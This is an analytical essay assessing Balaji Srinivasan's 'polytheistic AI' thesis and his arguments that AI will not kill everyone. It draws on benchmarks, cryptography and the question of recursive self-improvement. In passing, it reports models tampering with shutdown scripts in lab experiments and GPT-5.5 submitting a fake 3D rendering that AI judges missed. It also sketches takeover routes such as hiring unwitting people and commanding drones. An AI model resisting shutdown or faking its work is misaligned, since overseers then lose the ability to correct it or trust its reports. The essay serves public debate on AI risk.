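# Balaji Srinivasan on AI risk, AI doom and "polytheistic AI"

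## What does Srinivasan mean by "polytheistic AI", and is the world turning out that way?

Balaji Srinivasan is an American investor, entrepreneur and writer. He co-founded Counsyl, which sold genetic tests to couples planning to have children. He also taught statistics at Stanford University and became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He joined the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as chief technology officer when it bought another of his companies. In his book *The Network State* (2022), he proposes that an online community can acquire territory and seek diplomatic recognition, becoming what he calls a network state. He later founded Network School, a residential community for people who like that idea.

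Since 2023 he has also argued against AI doom, the view that advanced AI may well kill humanity or permanently take control from it. The dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people do. Many who fear doom picture one AGI that outgrows every rival, a future Srinivasan calls monotheistic AI. He expects polytheistic AI, in which rival groups build many strong AIs that reflect their own cultures. Some of these would be open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

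### From a post on X to an essay

In an early argument for polytheistic AI, posted on X in November 2023, Srinivasan said that China's existence alone means there will be at least two AGIs. He added that the physical world has too much friction for the first superintelligence to take over before others arrive to balance it.

He expanded on this idea in December 2023 in a conversation with the podcast host Nathan Labenz, Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*. He forecast three poles: American technology under American regulation, Chinese technology under Chinese regulation, and a global, decentralized sphere outside both countries' regulation and funded by cryptocurrency. He said China's strength was that it had spent two or three decades making its own versions of American products under state control, and could order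 its population to produce and clean training data. The decentralized sphere's strength was that it could ignore copyright and train on every film, song and book. He hoped India would do for AI what it had done for medicines, where it disregarded Western patents and built a generic drugs industry.

Srinivasan means the religious language partly literally. He imagined an AI that appears as Jesus, or as Singapore's founding prime minister Lee Kuan Yew, speaks the believer's language and knows their culture's history. Engineers would maintain it as priests maintain a temple. Each civilization would have its own god of this kind, and the gods would fight.

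Srinivasan's later essay *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* bases the argument on the AI market instead of India and China. The essay links to a July 2025 Andreessen Horowitz podcast, so it dates from that month or later. It says that many factions have built models, that the models have converged on similar capabilities, and that nobody has a huge lead. From this Srinivasan infers a balance of power between "human/AI fusions". He also says AI is "arguably" decentralizing "right now", because there are so many AI companies, small teams can do more with AI, and many good open models are on the way.

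"Polytheistic AI" therefore covers a forecast about who will build strong AIs, an observation about how close existing ones are in strength, and an explanation of why other people expect a single winner. One of these can be right while another is wrong. If three companies around San Francisco had equally strong models and nobody else came near, the observation would be correct, but the forecast that many cultures will build their own strong AIs would be wrong.

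It is also unclear what Srinivasan counts as many. Labenz asked him to imagine a world full of identical AIs, each as capable as Elon Musk, that anyone could copy at will. Srinivasan answered that this was his polytheistic scenario, since a different human would be typing instructions into each copy. That holds only as long as the humans control their copies. A million instances of one model would share the same trained habits and a single developer able to update or withdraw them, so they seem more like one god than many.

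### The vengeful god

In the same interview, Srinivasan complained that people who warn of doom think in Abrahamic terms rather than Indian or Chinese ones. His example was the paperclip story, in which someone tells a superintelligent AI to make paperclips and it turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. He linked it to the God of Genesis, who turns Lot's wife into a pillar of salt for looking back at Sodom. He said Indians grew up with many gods and find it easier to imagine many AIs.

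This may well explain why the paperclip story caught on in the West, but it does little to show that the story is wrong. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of the benzene ring from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and benzene is still a ring. A belief's origin matters when nothing else supports the belief, so someone who learns that they hold a view only because of their upbringing should hold it less firmly. But the expectation of one dominant AI rests on an argument about feedback, discussed below, and its inventor's religious upbringing has no bearing on whether that argument is sound. And if an Abrahamic upbringing discredits the expectation of one AI, a Hindu background ought to discredit Srinivasan's expectation of many.

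The parallel is loose in any case, because a vengeful god punishes people for something they did, while the paperclip AI kills them because they are made of usable material. The doomers also haven't treated their forecast as a creed. Labenz pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, had expected something wildly overpowered to emerge suddenly from game-playing AI like DeepMind's, and had since said publicly that he was revising his views.

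### How close the rivals are

Unlike the diagnosis, the observation can be measured. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index that equally weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. It rebuilt the index in October 2026. New models reached the top in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and its page for the leader, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

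| Model | Developer | Index score, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google (US) | 60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Moonshot (China) | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | DeepSeek (China) | 32 |

Srinivasan's observation holds at the very top, where only five points separate the best models of the three leading companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the October index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, so a customer's choice of setting can matter more than the choice of company. The order at the top also depends on the test. In October, five developers, including Meta and Moonshot, each had a model that came first on at least one of the nine evaluations. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra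 first, rather than Claude Fable 5.2, on a set of 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law.

Dozens of models exist, but only a handful are similar to the best, and they come from fewer companies than "many factions" suggests. Scores on the index drop by fourteen points below Google, and the median model scores 40.

For open-weight models, the gap is more informative in time than in points. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Lags at release have shown no steady trend. They were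 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026.

Other measures give somewhat longer delays. The research group Epoch AI put the average at four months for early 2026, about the gap in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In hacking and computer security, the best open model was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with different tests in October, the open-weight deficit went from 3 points to 12. The two figures are not on the same scale, but 60% of the new index rests on private questions or held-out answers, which developers cannot tune their models to, so the older, more public tests may have overstated the open models' ability.

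America and China each have strong AIs, as Srinivasan forecast in 2023, and the best Chinese open model is about three months behind the American frontier. No Indian developer led any of the nine evaluations. The leading open-weight models come from companies, several of them in China, rather than from the dissident technologists outside the reach of Washington and Beijing whom he pictured as the decentralized pole. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models, for which the developer publishes only the trained weights, from open-source models, which also come with the training data and code. Non-profit groups such as Ai2 and EleutherAI make open-source models, which would be closer to what Srinivasan described, but none of these is among the leaders. He set no date for the forecast, so it could still come true, but so far the decentralized AI that people can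 download depends on a few firms continuing to give it away.

### Could one developer pull away for good?

A close race today is weaker evidence for polytheistic AI than it looks, because people who expect one AI to win also expect a close race until an AI becomes good enough to speed up its own development. Labenz made a version of this objection in 2023, arguing that the tripolar analysis assumes AI will stay a fairly normal technology and probably fails if it doesn't.

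The mechanism in question is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. A simple model brings out what it would take. Let C stand for an AI's ability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dC/dt = k·C^p

where k is the speed of the improvement loop and p measures returns, that is, how far a gain in ability helps to produce the next gain. If p is below 1, returns diminish and a rival who started later closes the gap in relative terms. If p is above 1, growth runs away: the leader's ability shoots up while the follower's is still modest. In between, at p = 1, growth is exponential and the ratio between leader and follower stays fixed at 2^(L/T), where L is the follower's lag and T is the time in which ability doubles.

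In that middle case, a lag in days means very little unless we know how fast ability is growing. With Kimi 93 days behind, the leader is about 20% ahead if ability doubles every year. The leader has almost nine times Kimi's ability if it doubles every month, and about ten thousand times if it doubles every week. Ability has no natural unit, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, Srinivasan infers a balance of power from the absence of a huge lead, and that inference also requires the loop to be slow compared with the lag.

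Computing power affects k. A developer with far more chips can run more experiments and train larger models, so its advantage widens every year even if p = 1. It could also spend its revenue on more chips, keep its discoveries secret and use its best model only in-house. If that model were good enough at hacking, it might sabotage rivals' training runs.

Other things hold a leader back. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) noted in *gw's Shortform* that outside estimates for the largest training runs are usually three to four months. A company three months ahead therefore has time for roughly one such run before its rival reaches the same point, though it can improve the software around a model much faster. Chips and power stations also take time to build. A leading AI, or the company or state behind it, might be able to beat any one competitor and still lose to all of them together. Coalitions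 have often contained the strongest power in Europe this way. For a single AI to win permanently, the loop has to be fast, its returns must not fade, and the winner has to turn ability into control before rivals catch up or join forces. Those conditions are demanding, so several AIs are the likelier outcome as long as the loop stays slow.

Whether it is staying slow came into question in November 2026, when OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before the second stage, reinforcement learning, which trains it to solve problems and follow instructions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of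 its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

Either the start of recursive self-improvement or a company catching up could produce an acceleration like this. gw takes the second view, that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The timing fits, since a model that OpenAI's president had described in those terms appeared around March 2026.

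A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that another pseudonymous writer began in 2024, makes a related point about Epoch AI's index of capabilities. OpenAI's rate of progress on that index roughly doubled in 2024, and OpenAI overtook the others. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI. If every company gets the same one-off boost at a different time, no company keeps the lead, which closely fits Srinivasan's idea of polytheistic AI.

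Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a finished model can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. METR researchers discussed this mismatch in a note dated 5 December, according to Techkoll's AI-written summary, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Two broad indexes of capability do not have the break that appears in OpenAI's loss, and the researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. So the best public evidence for a sudden acceleration comes from one company and one kind of measurement, and it does not yet show a runaway.

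The people running the research are less relaxed about what comes next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. He has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing his company's curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Such limits would probably favour plurality, but only if the leading laboratory actually waited at each one and gave the others time to catch up. Anthropic has warned that laboratories held back on pretraining could put more effort into reinforcement learning, or use the pause to find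 better training methods.

Outsiders would struggle to notice a company pulling away, and it could be well ahead for months before any public ranking showed it. Raschka's lags compare models on sale to the public, and he adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Pachocki, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), acknowledged that publishing the loss figures tells competitors where OpenAI stands, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic let METR study how far AI was speeding up its research, but METR's evaluators disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. They added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations,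 and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

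## What does he mean by saying that AI makes everything fake and crypto makes it real again?

Srinivasan expects AI to give everyone the problem faced by outsiders who cannot check a laboratory's evidence. "AI makes everything fake, and crypto makes it real again," he said in a podcast clip from November 2025, according to U.Today's *Crypto vs AI*. By crypto he means cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes and signatures, and blockchains, the shared ledgers that use cryptography and are very hard to alter once written. Information on such a ledger is called "onchain".

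### Cheap to make, expensive to check

The slogan rests on a claim about costs. In *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, Srinivasan describes AI's work as "middle-to-middle", because a person still has to tell the AI what to do and check the result. As AI makes the work in between cheap, spending moves to prompting and verifying. By April 2026 he was arguing that AI also makes checking itself more expensive, according to the Andreessen Horowitz podcast *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026).

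Some AI output is harder to check than others. People spot a misplaced button or a six-fingered hand at a glance. But Srinivasan said in The Network State Podcast's *Benedict Evans on decades of disruption* (2025) that if an AI produces a page of unfamiliar mathematics, you have to be Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, to know whether it is gibberish.

AI pictures can make everything fake even though the eye checks pictures well, because "verifying" covers two different jobs. A designer who asked for a red bicycle can see at once whether she got one, but a newspaper reader can't tell from the picture whether the bicycle was ever in the street. Cryptography can help the reader by showing where the file came from. It doesn't help a lawyer who has to find out whether an AI's brief misquotes a case, because a cryptographic signature doesn't show that the quotations are accurate.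 Much of the checking that Srinivasan's essay describes is the lawyer's kind, so crypto would relieve only part of the work he says AI creates.

His other remedy is social. Speaking at the SuperAI conference in June, Srinivasan (2026, *Personal, Private, Programmable*) predicted that people would withdraw into "trusted tribes". Members of a tribe know that everyone in it is human, so they share code and context and become very productive with AI. Between tribes, anyone can send a million recruiting or sales emails, so people stop reading messages from strangers. He expects this to create many jobs in verification, attestation and notarization. Tamati (2026), in *AI Doesn't Take Your Job—It Makes You the CEO*, quotes him as saying in April that AI makes the internet "a lot more like the Chinese internet", which she describes as a set of private groups with a sharp boundary between insiders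 and outsiders.

In hiring, that would make a personal introduction count for more and a good application from an unknown person count for less. It's a plausible response to spam, but it would hurt capable people without connections and employers who never hear of them. Another way to deter spam is to charge for it, as Srinivasan's former company Earn.com did by having strangers pay to email people. At ten cents a message, a million recruiting emails would cost $100,000, whether a human or an AI wrote them.

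In journalism, he wants proof that readers can check for themselves. a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2026), another April podcast, is subtitled "Prove Correct, Not Just Go Direct", where going direct means addressing the public without using reporters. He also debated the journalist Taylor Lorenz in a16z's *Balaji and Taylor Lorenz on AI and Media*, which covered cryptographic verification and "webs of trust" alongside the role of journalism and public accountability. Signatures would help a company show that a statement is its own, but they would be less useful for finding out what the company has left out, which is a large part of a reporter's job.

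### What a signature on a photograph proves

Suppose a photographer wants readers to be able to check that a picture of a flood came from her. She needs a private key, a secret number that lets her sign files, and a public key, a matching number that she can show to anyone. With the signature method that Bitcoin uses, she would proceed like this:

1. She runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, z. Changing one pixel gives a completely different z.
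2. Her private key is a random whole number, d. Her public key is Q = dG, where G is a fixed point on a curve and dG means adding G to itself d times by a special rule. Computing Q from d takes a fraction of a second. There is no publicly known way to get from Q back to d in a practical time on today's computers.
3. To sign, she picks a fresh random number k. She takes r from the horizontal coordinate of the point kG and computes s = (z + rd)/k, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed large number. The pair (r, s) is her digital signature.
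4. A reader hashes the file again and computes (z/s)G + (r/s)Q. Since Q = dG, this equals ((z + rd)/s)G, which is kG. If its horizontal coordinate gives r, the signature is valid. The reader never sees d or k.
5. She puts a hash of the photograph and signature in a Bitcoin transaction. Each block of transactions contains a hash of the block before it, so anyone who wanted to backdate the record would have to redo the computing work for that block and every later one.

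The reader now knows that someone with the private key approved this exact file, that nobody has changed it since, and that it existed by roughly the time of the block. He still can't be sure there was a flood, because the photographer could have staged the scene, photographed a screen or signed an AI-generated image, or a thief could have used her key. Srinivasan described such a record more carefully in 2023, when he told Cognitive Revolution that it shows the key's holder "asserted that this object existed at this time". That is correct, but it is a much weaker claim than that crypto makes the object real.

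A signature is still worth having. An impostor cannot put the photographer's signature on a fake, and the photographer cannot later disown a picture she signed without claiming that somebody stole her key. But readers can infer very little from a missing signature until most honest photographers sign their work.

The reader also has to know that the key is hers. Srinivasan says that hundreds of millions of crypto wallets have solved the "public key infrastructure" problem, by which he means getting people to keep a private key both secret and within reach. Wallets do give people a strong reason to do this, since losing the key means losing the money. But a stranger can't tell from a wallet whose key it is unless someone vouches for the key or the two people meet. Trusted tribes and cryptography therefore work well together, because members could exchange public keys in person and then recognize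 each other's messages from anywhere.

The leading provenance system for photographs, C2PA, also called Content Credentials, uses digital signatures without a blockchain. Cameras and editing programs attach a signed record of a file's origin and changes, and certificate companies vouch for the keys. In September 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III camera would sign a picture it had not taken if the user loaded it through the multiple-exposure feature. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked its certificates. The following month The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it was artificial. The signature mathematics worked in both cases, but the camera signed a picture it shouldn't have, and the other seven platforms didn't show users the record.

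Money on a blockchain has the same weak point. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit after tampering with the web page its staff used to approve transfers. The staff signed with their real keys, so the blockchain treated the theft as a valid payment. Srinivasan's favourite example, the collapse of the exchange FTX in 2022, has a similar limit. U.Today recounts that he pointed to the onchain transfers as the verifiable part of an AI's summary of the collapse. Those transfers show which address paid which and when, but investigators still had to establish who controlled the addresses and what FTX had promised its customers.

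### Is the mathematics beyond AI?

Srinivasan's essay makes the stronger claim that AI "provably" can't solve cryptographic equations. He also relies on that claim when he argues that private keys will keep any one AI from seizing all the world's robots.

Blind guessing is hopeless. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion trillion of them every second would need more than 10^45 years to try them all. If an attacker can see the public key, the best publicly known general method for Bitcoin's curve takes about 3 × 10^38 steps, which would take the same machine about ten million years. That is still far out of reach, but one clever idea has already removed nearly all of the 10^45 years, and nobody has proved that there isn't a better one.

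Srinivasan allowed for part of this in 2023, when he said some of his argument would fail if someone proved P = NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. Finding a private key is in NP because anyone can check a candidate d by computing dG, so if P = NP, a fast method for finding one exists in principle.

His caveat is too narrow, though. A proof that P and NP differ would show that some problems in NP are hard, but finding Bitcoin keys might not be one of them. For Bitcoin to be secure, finding the key would also have to be hard for nearly every key, not just a few. His claim should therefore say "as far as anyone has published" instead of "provably".

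AI has begun to test that. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with an unreleased model, neither of which affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green assessed them in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). One attack roughly halved the bits of security of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. A scheme designed to withstand 2^128 steps would then withstand only 2^64, which a well-funded attacker could manage. Green thought it significant that the attack used well-known tools, but more thoroughly than people had. The other attack modestly improved on a 2013 result against a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, and remained far from practical. He thinks public-key systems are more exposed than ciphers like AES, because they depend on a few neatly structured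 problems that too few people have studied.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards agency. Those standards are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the NIST standards by mid-2027, several years early.

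Rumours had spread that an AI had broken RSA-2048, which secures much online finance. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break it, and Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, also judged the rumours overblown. Bitcoin's signatures, however, use elliptic curves, like the one in the photograph example. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the joint statement leaves open whether the weaknesses affect them.

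If somebody found a practical way to compute the private key d from the public key Q, they could sign transactions as the owner and the blockchain would accept them. The coins most at risk are those whose public keys are already visible. Stone (2026), in *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?*, put these at about 6.26 million bitcoins, or 31% of the supply, in October. Nobody had shown a working attack at that point. Coinbase's head of cryptography, Yehuda Lindell, saw "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics had weakened, while Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation warned that AI might break it within months in the worst case.

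Srinivasan predicted in June that attackers would hit blockchains first and that developers would then harden them, because a public ledger full of money works as a bug bounty. That forecast is reasonable for faulty programs, but replacing Bitcoin's signatures is harder because the whole network has to agree and owners then have to move their coins. In October the proposed upgrade was still a draft.

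Unfakeable signatures could still be possible even if elliptic curves were broken. One of NIST's post-quantum methods builds signatures from hash functions alone, so it doesn't rely on the kind of structured problem Green worries about. Its signatures are much larger, at roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, compared with about 70 bytes for Bitcoin's. Old photographs would also keep some protection. Bitcoin's timestamps rely mainly on hashing, so people could still tell a signature timestamped before the break from a later forgery.

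### Checking without a blockchain

Srinivasan has a financial interest in how much of this needs a blockchain, though that doesn't determine whether his arguments are sound. He used to work at Coinbase, and the conference session *How AI & Bitcoin Are Upending The World As We Know It* listed him as an early investor in crypto ventures including Celestia and Farcaster.

A blockchain is most useful when people who don't share a trusted record-keeper need to agree on the order of events, as with digital money. A simpler system can timestamp a photograph. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a weekly hash of its customers' records in The New York Times classifieds, so anyone who wanted to backdate a document would have had to alter every library's copy of the newspaper.

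In his essay, Srinivasan contrasts probabilistic AI with deterministic crypto and concludes that crypto is "roughly what AI can't do", but ordinary deterministic programs can also hold AI to strict rules by checking its work. Lean, for instance, is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small program can check step by step, without a private key or ledger. The program rejects any step that doesn't follow, so people can know that a proof is valid even if its author is unreliable and they aren't expert mathematicians themselves.

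The same approach works for some software. Programmers write down a property they want a program to have, such as never crashing with a memory error, and a proof checker confirms a proof that the program has it. Writing such proofs by hand is slow. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. In June Srinivasan had said that checking the hidden part of an application means sitting down and reading through a possibly explosive number of cases, but a proof covers all the cases in its statement at once.

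People still have to read the theorem being proved. Cryptography Engineering warns that a Lean proof is only as good as the theorem's wording, which often takes an expert to judge. For example, a proof that a payment program never crashes doesn't show that it pays the right person. So part of Srinivasan's middle-to-middle picture still holds. AI can take over much of the checking, but someone has to decide what to check, which is close to what he calls prompting. He described combining AI's guesswork with strict computer logic as an open research problem, but people now do it routinely in mathematics.

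Cryptography can also check calculations on private data. In 2023 Srinivasan gave the example of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a result is correct without disclosing the information behind it. A hospital could prove how many of its patients carry a certain genetic variant without revealing any genomes. An outsider would know that the hospital had counted correctly, but would still have to trust that the genomes came from real patients.

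## Why does he think AI will not kill everyone, and do his arguments hold?

Srinivasan expects several limits, including cryptography, to stop AI from killing everyone. In the 2023 interview with Cognitive Revolution, he argued that AI cannot predict far ahead, has no body, can't count on people to act for it, has an off switch and depends on its user. In *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* he added that every use of a model costs money, and called AI under these limits "constrained AI". Cost is probably the weakest limit, since it restrains a hobbyist far more than a government.

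### Chaos

Srinivasan argued that chaos limits what even a superintelligence could predict. He was replying to a scenario that people who fear doom sometimes imagine, in which a superintelligence deliberates for the equivalent of a million years and then makes one unbeatable move. In a chaotic system, such as turbulent air, tiny differences at the start grow into huge ones, and he said someone could even design a system so chaotic that no AI could forecast it.

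He gave no figures, but a simple case shows how strong the limit is. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. A starting error of e becomes e·2^t after t days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches some size E, so it lasts

T = log₂(E/e) days.

Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely divides e by 1,000, which adds log₂(1,000), or about ten days. Measuring them a million times more precisely adds only about twenty days.

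That is a good reason to doubt the single perfect move. But the limit applies to every planner, and people have often taken power without long forecasts. Officers staging a coup need to know where the president is that night and adjust when something goes wrong, but they don't need to predict next year's economy. Srinivasan said that people have to react to chaotic systems in real time. That favours whoever reacts fastest, which could well be an AI.

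Chaos can also reduce the effort needed to steer a system. In the 1980s NASA sent an old satellite to a comet on very little fuel, because small nudges at the right points in its orbit had large effects later. The essay's claim that AI "provably" can't solve chaotic equations is also too strong, since weather is chaotic and AI forecasts it well for several days.

Srinivasan also thought in 2023 that AI did best where the rules stay the same, as in chess or English grammar. In a market, the same move stops working once other traders notice it and trade against it. An AI trying to seize power would face people who adapt in this way, although they would also have to adapt to the AI.

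### Robots, or people instead of robots

Srinivasan asks what actuator, or physical means of acting on the world, an AI would use to kill people. "I hit enter. What kills me?" he asked his host, Nathan Labenz. He had built a genome-sequencing laboratory with industrial robots and knew how hard it is to turn software into movement. To survive without human help, he said, an AI would need robots that could dig up ore, build data centres and generators, and defend them against people. He thought this would take hundreds of millions of internet-connected robots, perhaps a billion. By the time that many exist, he expects different owners to control them with different private keys, so that no single AI can command them all.

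The world is still far from that number. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, but machines such as welding arms can't mine. Drones are spreading faster. Ukraine alone made about two million in 2024, but most were for human pilots to fly, and drones designed to explode on their targets can't build data centres.

But an AI would need far fewer machines to kill people than to replace them. Srinivasan writes in a later essay that "killer AI is already here, and it's called drones", and that every country is pursuing it. This partly answers his own question, because armies are building the actuators. An AI whose only goal was to rule could leave people to run the mines, and a badly designed one might do enormous damage without a plan for keeping its servers running.

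Private keys would divide control of the machines only as much as the machines' owners do. If a manufacturer uses one key to sign the software updates for every robot it sells, stealing that key could be enough to take over all of them. And if an army puts an AI in charge of its drones, the AI can command them without breaking any cryptography.

Srinivasan considered only two ways an AI could kill people, through drones or through humans under its influence. It could also use a disease. He answered that the human immune system evolved to fight new viruses, but immunity did not save the millions who died of smallpox in the Americas after Europeans arrived. In the same interview he said that government-backed research had probably caused covid, so he does take dangerous laboratory work seriously. His argument about nanotechnology was stronger. Decades after physicists and engineers first described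 self-replicating machines the size of molecules, nobody had built one, and a scenario in which an AI simply invents them leaves out the difficult part.

Srinivasan said that an AI would find it harder to use people as actuators than drones, because a drone obeys like a hand but a person has interests. If a chief executive and one employee can each win or lose, there are four possible outcomes. With n people there are 2^n outcomes, or 1,024 for ten people and about 10^301 for a thousand. Everyone wins in only one, and in most of the others somebody has a reason to defect. Start-ups give employees shares so that everyone gains from the same result. An AI with a thousand human followers would have to keep every one of them loyal.

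Counting 2^n outcomes makes this look harder than it is. An employer only has to make each worker's job better than leaving it, which is n problems, and a wage solves most of them. Walmart employs about two million people this way. An AI with money could hire people online for ordinary-looking work, and they wouldn't need to share its aims or know that their employer was a machine. Srinivasan's argument is much stronger when the purpose of the orders is obvious, because very few people would knowingly help to kill everyone. He also pointed out that states have experience dealing with cults and terrorist cells.

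### The off switch

Srinivasan thinks AI safety researchers have talked themselves into forgetting that computers can be turned off. Apple, Google and Microsoft can send an update to a billion devices, so a few executives could probably wipe out a rogue program. Failing that, people could cut the power or pour water on the machines. He said Bitcoin is the nearest thing to an unstoppable program, and that it survives only because millions of people keep it running.

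Bitcoin is a worrying example. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, but the network carried on because people elsewhere profited from it. An AI that ran payrolls, hospitals and air defences would have many more defenders. To shut it down, people would also have to notice the danger in time, agree that it was real and reach every copy. Some models have already tampered with shutdown scripts in laboratory experiments.

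The off switch is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Srinivasan's programme. A few executives can stop an AI only if it runs on systems they control, and as his decentralized sphere grows, there are fewer copies that anyone can switch off.

He answers that open weights provide a different kind of switch, because anyone who has a model's weights can search for inputs that make it fail. He compared these inputs to magic words. Labenz gave the example of FAR AI, a research group that beat a superhuman Go program with a strategy that any good human player would defeat. Srinivasan called his idea a conjecture, and the Go result does suggest that a brilliant AI can also be fragile. But an AI acting in secret would be unlikely to publish its weights, and attackers could use such inputs against the AIs that people rely on for protection.

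### Does AI still need its user?

Srinivasan's most frequent argument was that AI is amplified intelligence, a tool that multiplies its user's ability and does not act independently. He argued that cooking let early humans do some of their digestion outside the body, clothes replaced fur, and tools replaced claws, which left more energy for the brain. In his view, people have been part machine ever since, and AI is the next step. If it produces another twenty or thirty people as capable as Elon Musk, he said, that is just "a bunch of smarter humans on the planet".

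Labenz asked what would happen if this time were different. He said a programmer can turn a language model into an agent simply by giving it a goal and running it in a loop in which it plans, acts, looks at the result and plans again. Agents in 2023 tended to get stuck, but Labenz thought this was because of the quality of the models, which was improving quickly, rather than the design of the loop.

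He also doubted that humans would stay useful in the partnership. The best chess players were once humans, then teams of humans and computers, but now a human can't help the computer. The same might happen in medicine. Labenz described a new Google DeepMind study in which an AI working alone diagnosed difficult published cases better than doctors did with its help. Another team had found GPT-4 better than human experts at writing the reward signals that teach a robot hand to twirl a pencil.

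When Srinivasan asked again what would physically kill people, Labenz pointed to habitat loss. Humans hunted some large animals to extinction, but most of the species they have wiped out in recent times died out because people took over the land for other purposes. An economy run by AIs for their own ends could drive humans extinct in the same way, without any drone attacks.

Srinivasan took this as a prediction about jobs. He said some combinations of human and AI would outcompete others and some people would lose their work, but that this was still "normal world". He noted that about 40% of Americans worked in farming in 1900, and that other work replaced it. Labenz agreed that job loss alone wouldn't be an existential threat. Their views then proved closer than the argument suggested. Srinivasan said he expected AI to make more and more people economically marginal, or at least to cause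 massive disruption. He also said "maybe" to a future in which an AI brain at the centre of each civilization coordinates the people around it. In his later essay, he allows that someone may overcome today's limits.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests fairly directly how much AI still depends on its user. It gave AI agents real freelance projects, and human reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results. There were 240 projects, from architecture to animation, and the median one had taken a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later round. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

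Srinivasan writes that AI works "middle-to-middle" and that agents can't properly verify their output. Both statements described the best agents of 2025 well but are now wrong for about two projects in five. Part of the July improvement came from adding a second agent that opened the finished files, compared them with the client's brief and sent them back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 a project, compared with $50 for other models, so the scores don't measure the model alone.

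Other parts of his point about checking have held up better. 新智元 also reported that when AI judges replaced the human reviewers, they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake rendering of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model itself. In every project, a human client had also already decided what to make.

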